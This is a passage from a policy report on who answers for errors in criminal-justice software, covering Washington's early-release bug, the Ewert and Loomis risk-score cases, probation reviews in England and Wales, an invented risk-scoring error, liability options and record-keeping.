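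The department estimated that programming and testing the correction would take about 36 hours. Its information technology group postponed the work 16 times and finished it in January 2016, more than three years after the discovery. By then, the department had released about 3,000 people early. TVW's *Gov. Jay Inslee releases investigation report into DOC sentencing error* (2016) reports that prisoners released by mistake killed two people in 2015.

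The investigators criticised the lawyer's advice, the manager who kept postponing the work and could not explain why, and several senior staff who had received warnings and done nothing. They concluded that neither the governor nor the two heads of the department had known about the error before December 2015. Associated Press' *Governor Releases Early Prisoner Release Report* reports that they found no grounds for criminal charges. A rival investigation by Republicans in the state Senate blamed the governor and a former head of the department, as La Corte (2016) reported in *Senate Republicans blame Inslee for release of prisoners*.

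Some of the prisoners also suffered for the mistake. The Washington Governor's Office announced that most would get credit for their days in the community, but that those with time left to serve would go to work release or back to prison. They could lose the jobs and flats they had found since their release because of a formula they had never seen.

### Untested and undisclosed scores

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate.

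In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges held that the service had broken this duty. The service had long known of concerns that the tools were culturally biased and could have researched them, but it kept using the tools without checking them. The other two judges thought the law required only accurate records of the scores, not proof that the tools worked.

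The judgment puts responsibility on the agency that uses a tool, whoever designed it. Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong, which would have been very difficult. But his constitutional claims failed, partly because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. He lacked that evidence because the service had not done the research, a failure that had helped him win another claim.

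Ewert's remedy was a formal declaration that the correctional service had failed in its duty. In *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success in the SCC's*, which discusses the Ewert decision, Matychuk counts 18 years of litigation before this partial victory. Few participants could keep up a complaint that long, so an agency should check that its tools work for each main group before using them. HMPPS could start with the Success Wheel, which has had limited validation.

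Trade secrecy can also make a risk score hard to challenge. Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin for attempting to flee the police, after a tool called COMPAS rated him high risk. He argued that he could not properly contest his score because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose how it calculated scores.

The state's highest court upheld the sentence in July 2016. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, it found no violation of his rights because the sentencing judge had relied on other factors and had said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The court also required warnings for future judges about the tool's secrecy and its lack of validation in Wisconsin, as Today's General Counsel explains in *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*. The US Supreme Court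 declined to hear the case in 2017.

No one was held responsible for an error in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* because no one established that an error had occurred. Loomis could dispute the facts about his criminal history, but not the weight the formula gave them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the formula without hearing from Northpointe, the company that kept it secret. One justice noted in her opinion that she would have let Northpointe file a brief, but the court refused.

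A warning is a weak remedy because a judge who learns that a score is unvalidated still does not know how much to discount it. An agency has more bargaining power than a prisoner and should use it before signing a contract to require that the supplier let an independent expert inspect the software in confidence, and rerun any disputed result on the software version that produced it.

### The nearest human

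In the Loomis case, the judge's statement that he would have passed the same sentence without the score protected the score from challenge. A human decision can also protect a system's supplier from blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

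One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the indirect readings misled the operators. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The driver's job was to monitor the car, a role similar to that of an officer who checks software. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. The driver may also have been watching a video. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

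Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and investigators traced the fault to its software, not the technicians. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. An agency could likewise decline to name a culprit in the first weeks after an incident.

An officer who approves 400 progress summaries a month, at two minutes each, spends about 13 hours a month on them. If 1% contain a serious error, she will see 48 bad summaries a year, and even if she catches three-quarters of them, she will sign 12. If a participant described in one of those 12 commits a serious offence, an investigator will find her signature and ask how she missed an error that now looks obvious, probably without considering the 36 she caught.

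The argument for naming one person is that somebody must be answerable, and that a rule doing so prevents everyone from blaming everyone else. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. An officer whose name is on a summary may also read it more carefully. The early releases in Washington are good evidence for this argument. Yarmuth Wilsdon's investigators listed seven employees who knew about the releases and concluded that all but one had failed to address the problem.

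The agency should make a senior manager responsible for errors, because the officer has very little power to fix the system. She cannot correct the software or reduce the number of summaries. The manager should be able to do both and to suspend the software. The officer should answer for errors she could reasonably have caught, such as a summary that contradicted a phone call she had taken that morning.

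### Reviews of serious further offences

England and Wales already have a formal process for examining what went wrong in individual cases. The probation service must review how it supervised anyone charged with murder, rape or certain other serious crimes while on probation or within 28 working days after supervision ends. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records 872 notifications of such charges in 2024-25, up from 478 two years earlier, though fewer than 0.5% of people on probation are charged with such crimes.

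A manager from the region's review team examines the records, interviews staff and writes an action plan. The region usually reviews its own work. HMPPS headquarters checks the quality of about 80% of reviews, and the independent inspectorate checks the rest. In 2024-25, the inspectorate checked 90 reviews and rated 53% of them as requiring improvement.

Serious further offence reviews can examine software, but nothing ensures that they do. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Rules and guidance for the quality assurance of serious further offence reviews* (2021) covers whether staff completed assessments on time in tools such as OASys and used information systems properly, but not whether a tool's output was correct. Its list of people to interview ranges from the supervising officer to regional managers and outside rehabilitation services. The list omits software suppliers, although reviewers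 may add people.

A fault in national software would need a national remedy, but the reviews are weakest at identifying national improvements. The inspectorate judged that 69% of the reviews it checked identified enough improvements for local teams, but only 55% identified enough at national level. This may be partly because its guidance tells reviewers to treat national lessons as a last resort.

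Staff often feel blamed by the process. Ball and Moore surveyed 245 probation staff for the inspectorate in *Serious Further Offence reviews* (2026). Some 45% thought the reviews gave staff too few chances to learn, and 23% disagreed. A senior manager who oversees reviews told Ball and Moore that "accountability is pushed down". The survey may overstate the problem, because people with a bad experience had more reason to respond. But *After a serious further offence* (2026), which draws on two small interview studies, also found that reviews can focus on the individual officer instead of wider failings.

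Ball and Moore argue that blame makes people hide mistakes, and that staff can be accountable by explaining frankly what happened. Families may accept this kind of accountability more readily than officials expect. The inspectorate found that bereaved relatives rarely wanted to blame an individual and were keen to know that the service was learning from the case.

HMPPS is reconsidering the format of its reviews while it clears a backlog. In *A Response to: Serious Further Offence Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026), it set September 2026 as the target for evaluating its new approach. A revised format could also include a question about whether any software influenced how staff treated the person and whether somebody checked its output.

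### One incident from log to remedy

In this invented case, the man convicted of assault has left prison. He sees his officer every week and takes a digital programme at home.

| Date | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The supplier updates the software, which now counts a blank answer as 0, meaning "no problem" |
| 9 March | The man leaves 6 of 20 questions blank. His risk score falls from 31 to 19, and the software marks him as improved |
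| 10 March | The software recommends monthly meetings instead of weekly ones |
| 11 March | His officer approves 38 recommendations in 25 minutes, including this one |
| 24 April | He stabs a stranger outside a pub, and prosecutors later charge him with attempted murder |

On the day the participant is charged, the agency should copy the records and stop acting on the software's ratings. An analyst then compares his two questionnaires. Before the programme, he scored 12 points on the six questions about drinking and old friends, and 19 on the other 14. In March he left those six blank, which counted as zero, and again scored 19 on the other 14, so the whole 12-point improvement came from the unanswered questions.

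The agency should next find everyone else affected, which is more urgent than deciding whom to blame. Suppose it finds that 63 people received a false "improved" rating and that officers reduced contact with 41 of them. Apart from the person already identified, 40 of those 41 may be getting into trouble now. Officers should call them within days, restore their meetings and explain that the agency made a mistake, so that nobody takes the change as a punishment.

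To confirm the cause, the supplier runs the man's answers through both versions of the software. The old version returns "incomplete", and the new one returns "improved". The supplier is therefore responsible for changing how the software treated blank answers without testing the effect or warning the agency. The agency is responsible for accepting the update without rerunning known cases, and for a process in which an officer spent about 40 seconds on each decision.

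The officer bears little of the responsibility, because her screen showed the score and the recommendation but not the six unanswered questions. She would bear more if the screen had shown those questions in red, or if the man's sister had phoned to say he was drinking again. The man remains responsible for the stabbing.

#### Did the error cause the offence?

The victim would find it very hard to prove that weekly meetings would have prevented the attack. Suppose 4% of men similar to the attacker commit a serious attack within a year if they have weekly meetings, and 5% if they have monthly ones. Among 1,000 men with monthly meetings, 50 would attack someone, but 40 of them would have done so even with weekly meetings. The chance that weekly meetings would have prevented this particular attack is therefore only 20%, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%.

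Even the estimate of 10 extra attacks may be too high, because the study of parole in Georgia found no significant difference in rearrests when officers supervised parolees less strictly. HMPPS's *Notification and Review Procedures for Serious Further Offences Policy Framework* (2021) reaches a similar view from experience. It accepts that serious failings sometimes occur, but says there are relatively few cases where anyone could argue that the offence would not have happened without them.

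In the example, reduced contact leads to 10 more attacks, but none of the 50 victims could prove that theirs was one of the additional 10. An agency that worried only about lawsuits would therefore have too little reason to prevent such errors, and inspection and published reviews have to provide further incentive.

#### What each person should receive

The victim can apply to the government's criminal injuries scheme, which does not require him to prove that the agency was at fault. After a conviction he can also ask to see the review, which should explain the software error in plain language.

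The agency should correct the man's record, so that no parole board later reads that he improved and then attacked someone. It should recover the cost of the investigation from the supplier if the contract allows. The evaluator must recalculate any results that used the questionnaire after 2 March, because the same fault would have made the whole programme look more effective than it was.

### Who should be liable

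If the agency is liable, it has a reason to test software before buying it and to give staff enough time to check the output. It also chooses the supplier, the workload and the rules, and it can afford to pay. But the money comes from the public, and perhaps from the treatment budget. An agency worried about lawsuits might also supervise low-risk people more closely than necessary, because people rarely sue over unnecessary supervision.

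Making the supplier liable encourages better testing, because only the supplier can see and change the code. EU law is moving towards supplier liability. For products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product, so people injured by software can claim compensation from the maker without proving carelessness. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. The rules cover physical injury and recognised psychological harm, but not extra time in prison.

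Liability may lead a supplier to raise its price or refuse to serve high-risk participants, who need treatment most. The supplier may also insist that an officer approve every output, so that it can blame the officer if something goes wrong.

Making the officer liable would encourage careful reading only if she had time to read. Otherwise her safest course would be to refuse every reduction in contact. Officers who override risk levels already tend to raise them, and the threat of personal liability would probably lead staff to do so more often. Some staff would leave. An officer also could not afford to compensate a seriously injured victim.

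The agency should compensate the person harmed, then recover the money from the supplier if the software was at fault. This fits the Council of Europe's rule that public authorities remain responsible when they use AI. It also means that person deals with only one body, while the agency, which has the contract and the records, takes on the harder task of proving who was at fault. Officers should face discipline for dishonesty or for ignoring a clear warning, but not for missing an error they could not have seen in the system.

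### Records that let an agency trace an error

None of this works if nobody can reconstruct what happened. For each output that affects a participant, an agency needs to keep:

- **The version:** which software and language model produced the output, with the date and content of every update.
- **The input:** the participant's answers and any other data the software used, including blanks and later corrections.
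- **The screen:** what the officer saw when she made the decision, since a warning on another page may not have reached her.
- **The review:** who approved or changed the output, when, how long it took and what else they consulted.
- **The consequence:** what changed for the participant, such as his meetings, his programme place or his release date.
- **The repair:** who reported a fault, who must fix it, by what date, and who approved any delay.

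The last record would have been the most useful one in Washington, where the manager responsible for most of the delays kept no note of the reasons. The agency should automatically refer any overdue repair that affects release or supervision to a senior manager, and have staff make the calculation by hand until the repair is finished.

The contract must give the agency these records in a form it can read, even if the supplier goes out of business. It should also require the supplier to keep old versions of the software working so that the agency can rerun disputed scores.

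Deleting some records early protects participants' privacy, but an error can stay hidden for a long time. Washington's department took ten years to find its mistake. An agency can delete the text of a participant's conversations after a fixed period unless the participant has complained or an investigation has begun. It should keep the scores, the answers behind them, the software version and the decisions at least until the participant's sentence ends, and longer if it still uses the same formula for other people.
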